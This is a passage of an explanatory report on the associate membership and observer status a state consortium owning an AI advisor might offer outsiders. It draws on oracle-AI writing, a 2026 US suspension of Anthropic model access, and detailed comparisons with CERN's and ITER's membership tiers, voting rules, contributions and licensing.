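# Associate membership and observer status for states outside an AI advisor consortium

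## Who would be outside, and what partial membership means

Associate membership and observer status let a state take part in an international organisation without full membership. An associate usually pays less than a full member and receives less. An observer may attend some meetings but usually has no claim on what the organisation produces. States have long used both arrangements in bodies that run laboratories, write treaties or manage regional affairs. The same options would arise if a consortium of states came to own an AI advisor, a system that answers questions and gives advice better than human experts do but does not itself act in the world. The consortium would have to decide what to offer other states, and those states would have to decide whether to accept.

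### Why it matters who controls a system that only answers

AI safety researchers call a machine of this kind an oracle. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on how to control one, defines an Oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. By this definition, a pocket calculator is already a narrow oracle, and an AI advisor would be a very broad one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares oracles with other types of AI in his book *Superintelligence*. According to an online reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 15*, a "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of possibly very distant goals.

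Most of this literature is about safety and treats restricting an AI to answering questions as a safeguard. An oracle can influence the world only through its user, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out, and its designers can restrict it further, for instance to yes-or-no answers. This is less reassuring for a state that is not among the users, because only those who may question the system can use its influence. Suppose two governments are negotiating a trade agreement, and only one of them can ask the advisor which concessions the other would have to accept. The second government is then worse off than if nobody had an advisor, even though the advisor has only answered questions.

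Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be misused even if it works exactly as intended. He also thought that anyone who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI, and an owner who has only the oracle can still ask it for blueprints. So a promise that the system "only answers" gives outsiders limited reassurance about what its owners may do next.

In practice the owners would decide who may ask, what the system refuses, and who learns the answers. A dispute between the United States government and the AI company Anthropic in the summer of 2026 showed how such controls work. The parallel is partial because those models can carry out tasks as well as give advice, and they belong to a company under one government's law rather than to a group of states.

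The first question is who may consult the advisor. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specifics of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

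Access returned in stages. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes these partners as named entities on a government list, with major US firms and government agencies first in line. At the end of June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. But a July opinion column in Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, still described Mythos 5 as open only to vetted operators, who had to accept far stricter terms of use.

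A consortium can also control access less visibly, through what the advisor refuses to do. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model, but Fable 5 has additional technical restrictions against dangerous uses, and Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of trusted customers. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. A consortium could similarly give members a full version and associates a more restricted one, and truthfully describe both as access to the advisor.

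A state that relies on an advisor it does not govern has to assume that the owners could read what it asks. Anthropic required that it keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, so that it could study and block attempts to get round the safeguards. One condition for lifting the controls was that the company report malicious activity to the US government (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Both measures have an obvious security purpose, but a government's questions are sensitive in themselves. A record of everything a foreign ministry asked in the month before a border crisis would reveal a good deal about what it feared and planned.

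All these controls depend on the model staying on the owner's machines. Solicitors Journal compares the episode with the 1990s, when the United States tried and failed to restrict the export of strong encryption, largely because the technology became freely available around the world. Frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), by contrast, reach customers as a remote service and usually need a data centre to run, so the provider can cut a customer off. The article adds that open models, which anyone may download, keep improving and often need much less hardware. An excluded state's outside option, meaning the best it can do if it refuses the status on offer, depends heavily on how good these open models are. If they lag only slightly behind the advisor, the state can be choosy about the terms it accepts.

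### Why a consortium would probably be small

Cost is the most familiar reason to expect few members, but probably the weakest. The closest existing thing to a consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) puts the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year from public computers. According to the Élysée, no European country or company could assemble all this alone.

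High costs, though, are also a reason to pool resources and admit more members. The state consortium behind the laboratory is meant to be open to other states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. High costs mainly exclude states that can contribute neither money nor computing power, unless the members choose to support them. EFAI is also some way from being an AI advisor. It plans to work on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, and should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Its founders have not yet settled the licences that will determine what non-participants may reuse.

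Secrecy is a better reason. Each additional member adds people who know how the system works and networks that must be protected. Sobhan reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI to nuclear weapons on the day Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Whether or not the comparison is sound, officials who share his view will be reluctant to give a seat, and the confidential papers that come with it, to a state whose security services they distrust.

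Speed is another reason to keep the group of decision-makers small. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an international project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board. The United States would take the day-to-day decisions, and other countries would have meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, partly so that the project does not get bogged down in bureaucracy. The series is a work in progress, but it aims to find the best version of an international project, and it too limits who makes decisions and offers non-members benefits instead.

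Which states would be left out depends on who builds the consortium. Business Standard describes China as the only real competitor to the United States in frontier models, and reports that Beijing has been examining export limits on its best systems. A consortium built around the United States would therefore very likely exclude China, and one built around China would exclude the United States and probably its closest allies. A European consortium might be more open, but EFAI's seven founders are only a minority of the European Union's 27 members.

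A generous upper estimate of the consortium's membership is the 21 countries whose leaders, together with the European Commission, called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Those countries have not proposed to own an advisor together, but if they did, more than 170 of the 193 members of the United Nations would still be outside.

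Some excluded states could build a substitute, or at least threaten to, while others could not. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch". A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, seeks to ensure that access to strategically important AI does not depend on the discretion of foreign states. At the December summit in Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and that Europe should therefore invest where the risks of dependence are greatest (HotNews.ro, *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*). The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, calling the June order "a massive wake-up call".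 A poor country with no computing industry can draw the same lesson but do very little about it. An associate seat might therefore seem generous to its government, but inadequate to one that has its own project to fall back on.

### The ladder of statuses

*International Institutional Law* (Schermers and Blokker, 2025), the standard treatise on the law of international organisations, distinguishes between full members, associate members, partial members, affiliate members and observers. It devotes roughly ninety-five numbered paragraphs to full members, about twenty-five to observers, and about three to associate members. There is little general law of associate membership, and an associate's rights depend heavily on the rules of the particular organisation. *International Organizations and their Members* similarly describes the whole field as a set of common themes with many variations.

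Course slides from the University of Ferrara define associate membership as a special form of membership with limited rights, usually for colonies, national liberation movements or states that cannot become full members. Only the last of these fits the present case. A typical outsider to an AI consortium would be an ordinary sovereign state that the members had not invited, or that could not meet their conditions. The terms therefore need fixed meanings, narrower than general usage:

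| Status | Place in the governing body | Vote | Contribution | Claim on what the organisation produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | A seat, including in closed sessions | Yes | Full | Full |
| Associate member | A seat, but not in closed sessions unless invited | No | Reduced | A defined share |
| Observer | Admission to some meetings | No | Usually none | Usually none |
| Cooperation agreement | None | No | As the contract provides | As the contract provides, for particular joint work |
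| Nothing | None | No | None | None |

A closed session is a meeting that only full members and those they invite may attend. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has used all of these formal statuses, under almost the same names. Other bodies use the names less consistently, and an observer in one may have a larger role than an associate in another, so it is safer to look at the rights a status carries than at its title.

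In the University of Ferrara slides, partial membership means full membership of certain parts of an organisation, so it does not fit into a ranking of membership levels. A consortium could use it to give a state a vote on a safety committee, for example, but no say over the budget or the list of permitted users.

### Voice and vote

Partial voice means any right to be informed, to attend, to speak or to propose, without a right to vote. Associates and observers both have some of these rights, which they can use only to influence the people who vote.

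A voice can be valuable even without a vote. Schermers and Blokker divide decision-making into several steps, including initiative (who puts the matter forward), drafting, the search for consensus, and voting. A state without a vote could take part in every step except voting, if the rules allow it. Members have often settled most of the text before the vote, so a well-prepared non-voting delegation that speaks during drafting may change more than a full member that only votes.

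How much an associate loses by having no vote depends on the decision rule. In a seven-member body that decides by simple majority, the loss is modest, because a single vote changes the result only when the other six split three against three. Under unanimity, any member can block a decision alone, so an associate lacks a veto. Consensus, where the members adopt a text if none of them objects, can hide the difference between members and associates, because nobody counts votes and everyone in the room appears to take part on equal terms. But a member's objection blocks the text, while an associate's objection is only an argument that the members may reject.

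### Six tests of what a status is worth

No AI advisor consortium exists, so evidence about its associates and observers has to come by analogy from organisations that have such tiers or refuse them, and from published plans for multinational AI projects. The analogy is weakest for the product itself. A state that has received a laboratory's data can keep a copy, but an AI advisor gives answers one at a time, on request, and its owners can stop them overnight. Six things can still be compared across institutions.

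1. Information: whether the state sees the papers, budgets and plans, and how early. A government that hears of a decision only afterwards can neither object to it nor prepare for it.
2. The right to speak, in which meetings and at what stage. Outsiders may know of harms that no member has had reason to notice, and the members cannot weigh what nobody tells them.
3. Agenda influence, meaning the right to propose items or draft text. Without it an outsider can comment only on the subjects the members have chosen, and the subject it cares about most may never come up.
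4. Posts and contracts: staff jobs for the state's nationals and orders for its firms. These bring some of the money home, and also people who understand how the system works from the inside.
5. Output access, the right to use what the organisation produces, whether data, technology or, with an AI advisor, answers. For many outsiders this would be the main reason to want any status at all, since a seat in the room does not by itself help a health ministry plan for an epidemic.
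6. Security against withdrawal: who can suspend the status, on what grounds and with how much notice. A state that has rebuilt its ministries around the advisor's answers would be badly exposed if they stopped, and in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost two models in an evening.

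## CERN: associate members and observers

CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring near Geneva in which beams of particles collide at very high energy. Twelve European states founded the laboratory in 1954. By September 2026 it had 25 full members and eleven associates, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Several plans for a multinational AI project take CERN as their model. It is also a good first case because it publishes what it charges for an associate seat, and the written rules of its governing body, the Council, show fairly exactly what an associate gets in return.

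### The 2010 reform and its prices

For most of its history, CERN's members were European states. Other states could become observers, which Voss (2012), in *Opening CERN to non-European States*, described as an "honorary" status with a right to attend the Council's open sessions. By 2010 this arrangement no longer matched how physicists used the laboratory, because the LHC had drawn them from all over the world. Voss, who worked in CERN's international relations office, expected the next large machine to need worldwide funding and, with it, worldwide governance.

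A Council resolution of June 2010, printed in CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010), opened full membership to any state, regardless of location, and created an associate membership that was equally open. It also said that observer status for states would be phased out, with enough time for existing observers to negotiate another arrangement. CERN explained in its press release that international organisations could remain observers.

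CERN has two forms of associate membership. A regular associate can remain one indefinitely. A state that wants full membership must first spend at least two years as an associate "in the pre-stage to membership", which CERN's *Broader horizons ahead* described as obligatory. CERN normally expects this stage to last no more than five years.

Emmanuel Tsesmelis, then CERN's head of relations with associate and non-member states, explained associates' payments in a slide presentation, *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017). Payments are based on a state's theoretical contribution, the amount it would pay as a full member given its net national income. A regular associate pays at least 10% of that amount. A state in the pre-stage starts at 25% or more, and its payments then rise at a rate the Council agrees. No associate pays less than CHF 1 million a year.

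Because of this minimum, the discount for a small state can be much smaller than the headline rate of 10% suggests. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* shows Croatia and Lithuania each paying exactly CHF 1 million in 2026, without a vote, while Estonia pays CHF 2.07 million as a full member. States can also owe a one-off charge when they move up to full membership. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, owed CHF 4.1 million, or 1.25 times its annual contribution, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

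In return, an associate's nationals may apply for fellowships and limited-duration staff posts, and its firms may bid for CERN's contracts. Both the posts and the contracts have ceilings that depend on the state's contribution. Staff from a pre-stage state may apply for an indefinite contract only in exceptional cases, and staff from a regular associate may not apply for one. The terms have changed little since Tsesmelis described them. When Ireland gained admission in 2025, its nationals became eligible only for limited-duration posts and graduate programmes, according to AlphaGalileo's *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*.

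The ceilings can be very restrictive. According to Research Latvia's *Science Grows*, Latvian companies can win contracts only up to the amount that Latvia pays CERN each year, about CHF 1.06 million, and most of this already goes to the salaries of Latvians who work there. So each Latvian CERN hires reduces the amount that Latvian companies can sell to it. Latvia would no longer face the ceiling on contracts if it became a full member.

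Besides paying a contribution, an applicant must meet criteria that, according to Tsesmelis, include a solid base in particle physics, a sufficiently developed industry and a long-term commitment to the field. Ireland, for example, applied in November 2023, and a task force spent about a year checking whether it met the criteria. The Council then authorised the Director-General to send Ireland a draft agreement based on standard terms it had approved in 2019, with the size of the contribution still to be settled. Ireland accepted, and the Council admitted it in March 2025, as CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025) records. The Council takes such decisions by consensus, so a single full member can block an applicant. It decided on Ireland's admission in a closed session, which existing associate members had no right to attend.

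### From the agenda to the vote

The Council meets in three modes, which determine who attends and who receives the papers. The table follows CERN's rules of procedure, which took effect in July 2023 (CERN, 2023).

| Session | Full members | Associates | Observer states | Others | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Delegates and advisers | Representatives and advisers | Representatives | Anyone who wishes to attend | The substance of each statement, and the conclusions |
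| Restricted | Delegates and one adviser | Representatives and one adviser | Representatives, for items the Council agrees | People the President invites | All conclusions, and statements in debates that lead to a decision |
| Closed | Delegates only | None, unless the President invites them | None, unless the President invites them | People the President invites | Normally the conclusions only |

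Observers gain very little from their right to attend the Council's open sessions, since any member of the public may attend them too. Restricted sessions are more valuable, but an observer may attend only the items for which the Council agrees to admit it. An associate member has the right to attend the whole restricted session.

The Council's June 2010 meeting suggests what each type of session is for. Delegates approved the annual accounts in open session. They discussed the medium-term plan, the next year's budget and the enlargement policy in restricted session, and kept elections and the auditors' mandate for closed session. On that pattern, associate members hear the discussions of money and strategy but are absent for elections.

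An associate that wants the Council to raise the ceiling on associates' contracts must first get the subject onto the agenda. The Council's President draws up the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, after discussion in a preparatory group that also includes the two Vice-Presidents and the chairs of the finance and scientific policy committees. The Vice-Presidents are delegates of full members, and the President has normally been one too. A full member can request a Council document on a subject by writing at least a month ahead. Associates have no such right under the rules, so the associate would have to persuade the Director-General, the President or a friendly member to act for it.

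If the subject reaches the agenda, the President sends the agenda out at least 21 days before an ordinary session, and the papers normally follow at least 14 days before. The papers go only to those who may attend that session. If the President put the item into a closed session, the associate would receive neither the paper nor the minutes. This could easily happen, because the rules treat papers about CERN's relations with particular states as confidential in principle.

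The associate is much better placed in a restricted session. It receives the same papers as the members at the same time. The President calls on speakers, normally in the order they ask, and the rules do not reserve speaking for full members. A regular associate is therefore nearly equal to full members in access to information and opportunity to speak, except in closed sessions.

When the debate turns to the text, associate members again have fewer rights than full members. Only a full member or the President may propose an amendment, normally in writing and at least 48 hours before the session, and a full member must second it. An associate cannot propose an amendment even if it drafted the wording. Only full members may make procedural motions, including motions to postpone an item, send a proposal back or add something to the agenda, and a second member must support each motion before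 the Council votes on it.

Each full member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, while the budget needs two-thirds of those voting. Starting a new programme of activities or appointing a Director-General requires the votes of two-thirds of all full members, and admitting a new full member requires the votes of all of them. For some major decisions, the Council requires consensus instead. An associate's objection has no formal effect under any of these rules.

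An associate can make its case earlier, since it may also attend the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee. When a proposal needs the Finance Committee's support and fails to get it, the Council does not vote on it straight away. But members also have more formal weight in that committee. To recommend the annual progress report, for instance, the committee needs a simple majority of the members voting, and these must also account for at least 51% of all full members' contributions. An associate's contributions do not count towards the 51%.

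### India's bargain

India had worked with CERN for decades before it became an observer in 2002. It signed a cooperation agreement in 1991, according to CERN Courier's *India to become associate Member State* (2017), and later helped to build the LHC. CERN granted it observer status in recognition of this work. According to Lok Sabha's *India's Role in CERN Project in Switzerland* (2014), a minister's written answer to the lower house of India's parliament, India could attend Council meetings and receive Council documents but took no part in decisions. It owed no annual membership fee, but was still spending 300 million rupees a year on running the experiments, upgrading them and processing their data.

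India moved slowly toward associate membership. The country's atomic energy chief told the Press Trust of India that the previous government had left the matter pending for budgetary reasons (*India to seek CERN membership*, Business Standard). India became an associate member in January 2017.

India pays CHF 18.9 million in 2026 as an associate member. If this is the 10% minimum, it would owe about CHF 189 million as a full member, roughly CHF 170 million a year more than it pays now. That would be slightly more than the United Kingdom's CHF 185.7 million and second only to Germany's CHF 251.9 million. The CHF 189 million is an upper estimate, because India's full dues would be lower if its current rate is above 10%. The entry of such a large contributor would also change everyone's share.

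For that sum India would get one vote among 26, which would not change the outcome of most decisions. It would also get a veto over new members, a seat in closed sessions and access to permanent posts. The ceilings on its contracts and appointments would no longer apply, but the figures below suggest that India is not reaching them now. On these terms it is quite reasonable for India to remain an associate.

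India already pays more than each of 11 of the 25 full members, and about nine times as much as Estonia, but only full members can vote. CERN can answer that contributions follow national income, and that Estonia pays its full share while India pays perhaps a tenth of its own. This is a fair reply, but it may not persuade a parliament that looks at the total amount it is charged.

One of CERN's two measures of what a state gets back is the staff return, which compares the state's share of the staff with its share of the budget. A return of 1.00 means the two shares are equal. India's rose from 0.09 in 2020 to 0.32 in 2024, according to slides presenting the CERN Staff Association's views on hiring (Evrard (2025), in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*). India has therefore gained posts as an associate, but still has only about a third of the posts that would match its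 share of the budget.

For industrial return, CERN calls a state "poorly balanced" if its share of supply contracts falls short of its share of the budget. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists India as poorly balanced for both supplies and on-site services from March 2026 to February 2027. It marks Lithuania, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not India, among the associates that have reached their contract ceiling for the year. Indian firms could legally sell CERN more than they do, so India's problem is winning orders rather than the limit on them. Distance may be part of the explanation, since a company on another continent is badly placed to provide services on a site near Geneva.

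Associate membership has not visibly increased the number of researchers from India either. CERN counted 194 users (visiting scientists who work on its experiments) from Indian institutes in about 2016, when India was still an observer. CERN's *A Laboratory for the World* lists 207 in 2018, and the number was 158 at the end of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the number from China grew from 209 to 472, although China has only a cooperation agreement and no seat. China's growth shows that a country can greatly expand its scientific presence without a seat, but these totals also depend on research budgets and on how many particle physicists a country has, so they do not prove that India's seat made no difference.

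### Rank and weight

A state's formal rank at CERN is a poor guide to its importance to the laboratory. At the end of 2024, the United States, an observer, had 2,101 users, while all the associ

 members together had 602 (CERN, 2025). The United States had more users than any full member, including Italy with 1,657 and Germany with 1,260, and accounted for about one in six of the total.

| State | Status | Contribution in 2026, CHF million | Staff return in 2024 | Users at the end of 2024 |
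|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Full member | 251.9 | 0.30 | 1,260 |
| United Kingdom | Full member | 185.7 | 0.49 | 1,029 |
| France | Full member | 159.7 | 2.72 | 856 |
| Estonia | Full member | 2.1 | 0.27 | 27 |
| India | Associate | 18.9 | 0.32 | 158 |
| Pakistan | Associate | 2.0 | 1.16 | 35 |
| United States | Observer | No annual contribution | None listed | 2,101 |
| China | Cooperation agreement | No annual contribution | None listed | 472 |

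The American presence is possible because the experiments have their own finances and agreements. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, but it covers only part of the cost of the detectors and the teams that use them. Research institutes and their funding agencies, from both member and non-member states, pay for the rest under memoranda of understanding that specify what each will provide. A country can therefore gain influence over an experiment by paying for part of it. India has done this too. *India celebrates Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics awarded to LHC experiments*, from its Department of Atomic Energy, describes how India participates in governing several experiments and is represented on CERN boards and committees.

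The United States also supplies parts that CERN needs. Its laboratories are building superconducting magnets for the LHC's high-luminosity upgrade, which will increase the number of collisions. They are also making some of the devices that tilt the beams before they meet, and delays in that work have held up assembly in Canada. The associates' annual payments come to about 3.5% of what members and associates pay together. CERN could replace that money much more easily than the American magnets.

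This helps to explain why the plan to phase out observer states has only partly worked. CERN had four of them in about 2016: India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Only India took a paid associate seat. Japan and the United States are still observers, but Japan's status now covers only the LHC, and the American status only the LHC and its upgrade. Neither had to pay the annual fee for associate membership. A state with something the organisation needs can evidently decline associate membership and still have plenty of influence. For an AI advisor consortium, a country that makes essential chips or equipment might be in a similar position, but most excluded states would not.

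### Full members complain too

Full membership does not guarantee a state staff posts in proportion to its contribution. Germany pays about 20% of CERN's budget and has about 6% of the staff, according to Evrard. The United Kingdom pays 15% and has 7%. Together with the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, they provide almost half the budget, and all six are underrepresented on the staff. France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, have more than twice as many staff as their contributions would suggest.

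In April 2024, CERN's Director-General, Fabiola Gianotti, reported that several of these states had openly linked their support for the laboratory's future to better staffing. She said their backing for the Future Circular Collider, the much larger machine that CERN hopes to build after the LHC, might be "contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns" (quoted in Purvis, 2024, *Conscious hiring at CERN*).

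CERN responded with new hiring guidelines. Managers have to look for candidates from poorly balanced states at each stage of recruitment, and at most half of those who reach the final interview for a staff post may come from over-represented states. The guidelines raised the share of new staff from poorly balanced members from 21% in 2024 to 38% in 2025.

Purvis's version of the guidelines, written for one of CERN's departments, names eight poorly balanced states, all of them full members. India is not on the list, although its staff return in 2023 was 0.30, the same as Germany's. CERN does count associates in its overall target for shortlisting candidates from under-represented countries. But in that department, the states that could threaten the next collider got a specific remedy, and India did not.

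The Finance Committee's voting threshold may explain why. On the 2026 scale, the eight states pay just over 51% of all members' contributions, so if they all withheld their support, the committee could not reach the 51% it needs to recommend the annual report. India can make the same complaint at the same meetings, but it cannot back it with a comparable threat.

### Moving up and falling out

Five states had applied for full membership by the time CERN adopted the new policy: Cyprus, Israel, Serbia, Slovenia and Turkey (now Türkiye). Israel became a full member in 2014, Serbia in 2019 and Slovenia in 2025. Cyprus entered the pre-stage in 2016, but in 2025 the Council resolved to admit it as a regular associate instead (CERN, *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus*). Türkiye has been a regular associate since 2015. Two other states have become full members: Romania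 in 2016, by an older route, and Estonia in 2024. Research Professional News' *Estonia becomes Cern's 24th member state* (2024) described Estonia's application process as lasting six years.

Associates do become full members, but most of those promoted have been small and medium-sized states in or near Europe. None of the large associates (Brazil, India, Pakistan and Türkiye) has moved up. Cost is one likely reason, since the fee rises most for big economies. Becoming an associate can also take years. The Council authorised talks on an association agreement with Brazil in 2013, and Brazil became an associate only in 2024.

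The Council authorised similar talks with Russia in 2013, but Russia remained an observer. It was an important one, with 1,040 users at CERN in 2018, more than France or the United Kingdom. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended its observer status. On 25 March it also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation based at Dubna in Russia. *CERN International Relations Update* (Tsesmelis, 2024) still listed Russia as a suspended observer in November 2024. By September 2026 CERN no longer listed Russia as an observer, but it still listed JINR as suspended.

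An observer has little protection against losing its status. The Council grants the status by a two-thirds majority of all members, and its rules of procedure set out no grounds or notice period for withdrawing it. A full member is better protected, because the Council can end membership only for failure to fulfil obligations, and two-thirds of all members must agree. An associate falls in between, since it at least has a signed agreement that sets out its rights and duties.

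Losing formal status at CERN does not always end participation in its work. At the end of 2024, almost three years after the suspension, JINR still had 305 users at CERN, counted under its cooperation agreements with the laboratory. Russia no longer had its own entry in the table of users. By contrast, CERN waived the 2025 contribution of Ukraine, an associate member, and the full members covered the missing CHF 1.03 million. The security of a state's place at CERN thus depends a good deal on its political relations with the members, whatever its formal tier.

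### Why the missing vote costs little

Physicists in Russia can still read CERN's results. The laboratory's founding convention requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make it generally available. CERN appears to follow this rule. According to its first report on open science, which covers 2023 and 2024, others can freely obtain and reuse its results. The four largest LHC experiments submitted about 250 papers in 2025. A university in a country with no formal connection to CERN can use their findings on the same terms as one in a member state such as Germany.

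A vote is most valuable when the members are dividing something that others then cannot have. CERN mainly produces knowledge, which other countries can also use. When the Council decides how to spend the budget or which collider to build, it influences what physicists will learn, but it does not decide which countries may know the results, so an associate that disagrees with the decision still receives the science. This also makes it easier for a state to refuse associate membership, because it would still have access to almost everything the laboratory discovers.

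Publication does not pass on everything of value. In a 2014 answer to parliament, the Indian government mentioned experience with detectors, components for India's own accelerators and the chance to test equipment on a scale impossible at home. People gain these benefits by taking part. But a state can take part through a cooperation agreement or an experiment's own memorandum, as China and the United States do, so even for these benefits, participation matters more than a vote.

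The fiercest disputes at CERN concern jobs, which are scarce, so countries compete for them. An AI advisor's answers would be more like those jobs than like published physics, because the consortium could sell them, ration them or keep them secret. A state without a vote would have no say in that choice. ITER, the international fusion project, is a closer comparison than CERN because its members treat part of what they learn as intellectual property.

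## ITER: a closed membership

Seven partners are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France to show that fusion can work as a source of power. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a gas so hot that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The project is running late. According to 24 Канал's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, operation should begin in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen used as fuel, should begin in 2039.

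ITER's founding agreement has no equivalent to CERN's associate membership. A state either joins as a full member, with a vote and a right to all the results, or stays outside and must negotiate for any benefits.

### One class of member

China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, takes part on behalf of European Union countries. The full text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Under Article 4, the parties to the agreement are the members, and it creates no other category.

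Europe bears 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six members 9.1% each, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. Members contribute about nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, rather than in cash. Each member has a Domestic Agency, which places contracts with industry and delivers the parts. For example, South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the steel vessel at the centre of the machine, and Europe made the other five.

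The members govern the project through a Council, to which each sends up to four representatives. The Council must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change how the members share the costs, approve cooperation with outsiders or admit a new member. On most other questions, such as the annual budget and senior appointments, the members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, and the weight of each vote reflects the member's contribution.

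Any state or international organisation may ask to join under Article 23. The applicant notifies the Director-General, who must inform the members at least six months before the Council considers the request. The Council must approve the request unanimously, and it sets the conditions for joining.

These rules make it awkward to admit a small contributor. A new member that built 1% of the machine would carry little weight in ordinary votes, but it could block the other seven members on any decision that requires unanimity, just as Euratom can. Those decisions include admitting the next applicant. The Council may attach conditions to an accession, but the agreement does not mention membership without a vote.

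No state has joined by this route. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps the official list of parties. Its *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2020) lists the original seven, with no change since September 2007. The ITER Organization's membership page, which includes a January 2025 update, lists the same seven.

### India's admission in 2005

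India was the last member to join ITER, and it joined before the treaty existed. Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia had opened the negotiations in November 2001, according to EU Monitor, and others joined later. On 6 December 2005, the delegations met in South Korea and unanimously accepted India as a full member.

CORDIS's *India welcomed as seventh ITER partner* reported that, with India as a member, the participants could say they represented half the world's population. India also took on a share of the costs, and the delegations adjusted the other shares. The Indian government allocated 26.8 billion rupees to its part of the project over the five financial years to 2021–22, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of ITER Project* (2022).

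The timing probably helped India, because in the weeks around its admission the negotiators were still settling how ITER would make decisions, manage itself and handle intellectual property. India could therefore enter as a founder on the same terms as the others. A state that applies today would find the components already allocated, and the Council cannot reallocate them without the consent of the members concerned. States that want a place in an AI advisor consortium would do better to ask to join before the founders sign.

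### Who may use the results

Outsiders can eventually read ITER's scientific results. Article 10 of the ITER agreement requires the organisation to publish them or make them widely available, after a reasonable delay in which it can obtain patents or other protection. The technology a country would need to build its own reactor is harder to get, and an annex sets out who may use it.

A member or contractor that invents something while working on ITER may own the invention, but must give the other members a free and irrevocable licence to use it for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else. The ITER Organization owns what its own staff invent and licenses it to the members in much the same way.

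Technology that a company owned before it worked on ITER remains its property. If ITER needs that technology to build, run or repair the machine, the members again get a free licence for public research. Trade secrets have more protection. The company must let ITER use them, but it need only make its best efforts to license them to other members for payment or to sell those members the finished part.

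The annex gives no outsider a right to a licence. Members and the ITER Organization may license technology generated through ITER to "third parties of non-Members", but only under rules that the Council has adopted unanimously. The Council must be unanimous on the rules rather than on each licence, so it could in principle open the technology to outsiders with a single decision, but any one of the seven members could block that decision.

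If a Korean company develops a new sensor for ITER, a public laboratory in Japan can use the design for fusion research without paying, because Japan has a licence and may extend it to its own institutes. A laboratory in Brazil can use the design only if the Council's rules allow it and the owner agrees to a licence. Under the annex, the company could sell Brazil a sensor it had designed before ITER, because the restriction on members' licences covers only technology generated through the project. National export controls and the agreement's ban on transfers for military use might still stop the sale.

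Members' rights are also durable. Any member except Euratom, the host, may withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years. A member that withdraws still owes its contribution to the construction cost, but it keeps the licences it has already received. An AI advisor consortium could not easily offer rights that last this well. It could make a licence to a design irrevocable, but a state would have lasting access to the advisor only if it held a copy of the system, and the consortium would probably refuse to provide one.

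### Posts on paper and posts in fact

Under Article 7 of the agreement, the Director-General hires people for their qualifications but must consider whether each member's share of posts is fair given its contribution. Members may second staff to ITER and send visiting researchers. The article does not expressly bar nationals of non-member countries, but it gives their governments no basis for claiming posts.

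A member's claim is not very strong either. In April 2022, Sujeet Kumar, who sat in the upper house of India's parliament, asked whether India had sent only 25 staff to ITER instead of a "sanctioned" 100, and was therefore missing out on vital experience. He also asked whether India had fallen more than 10 billion rupees behind on its cash contributions.

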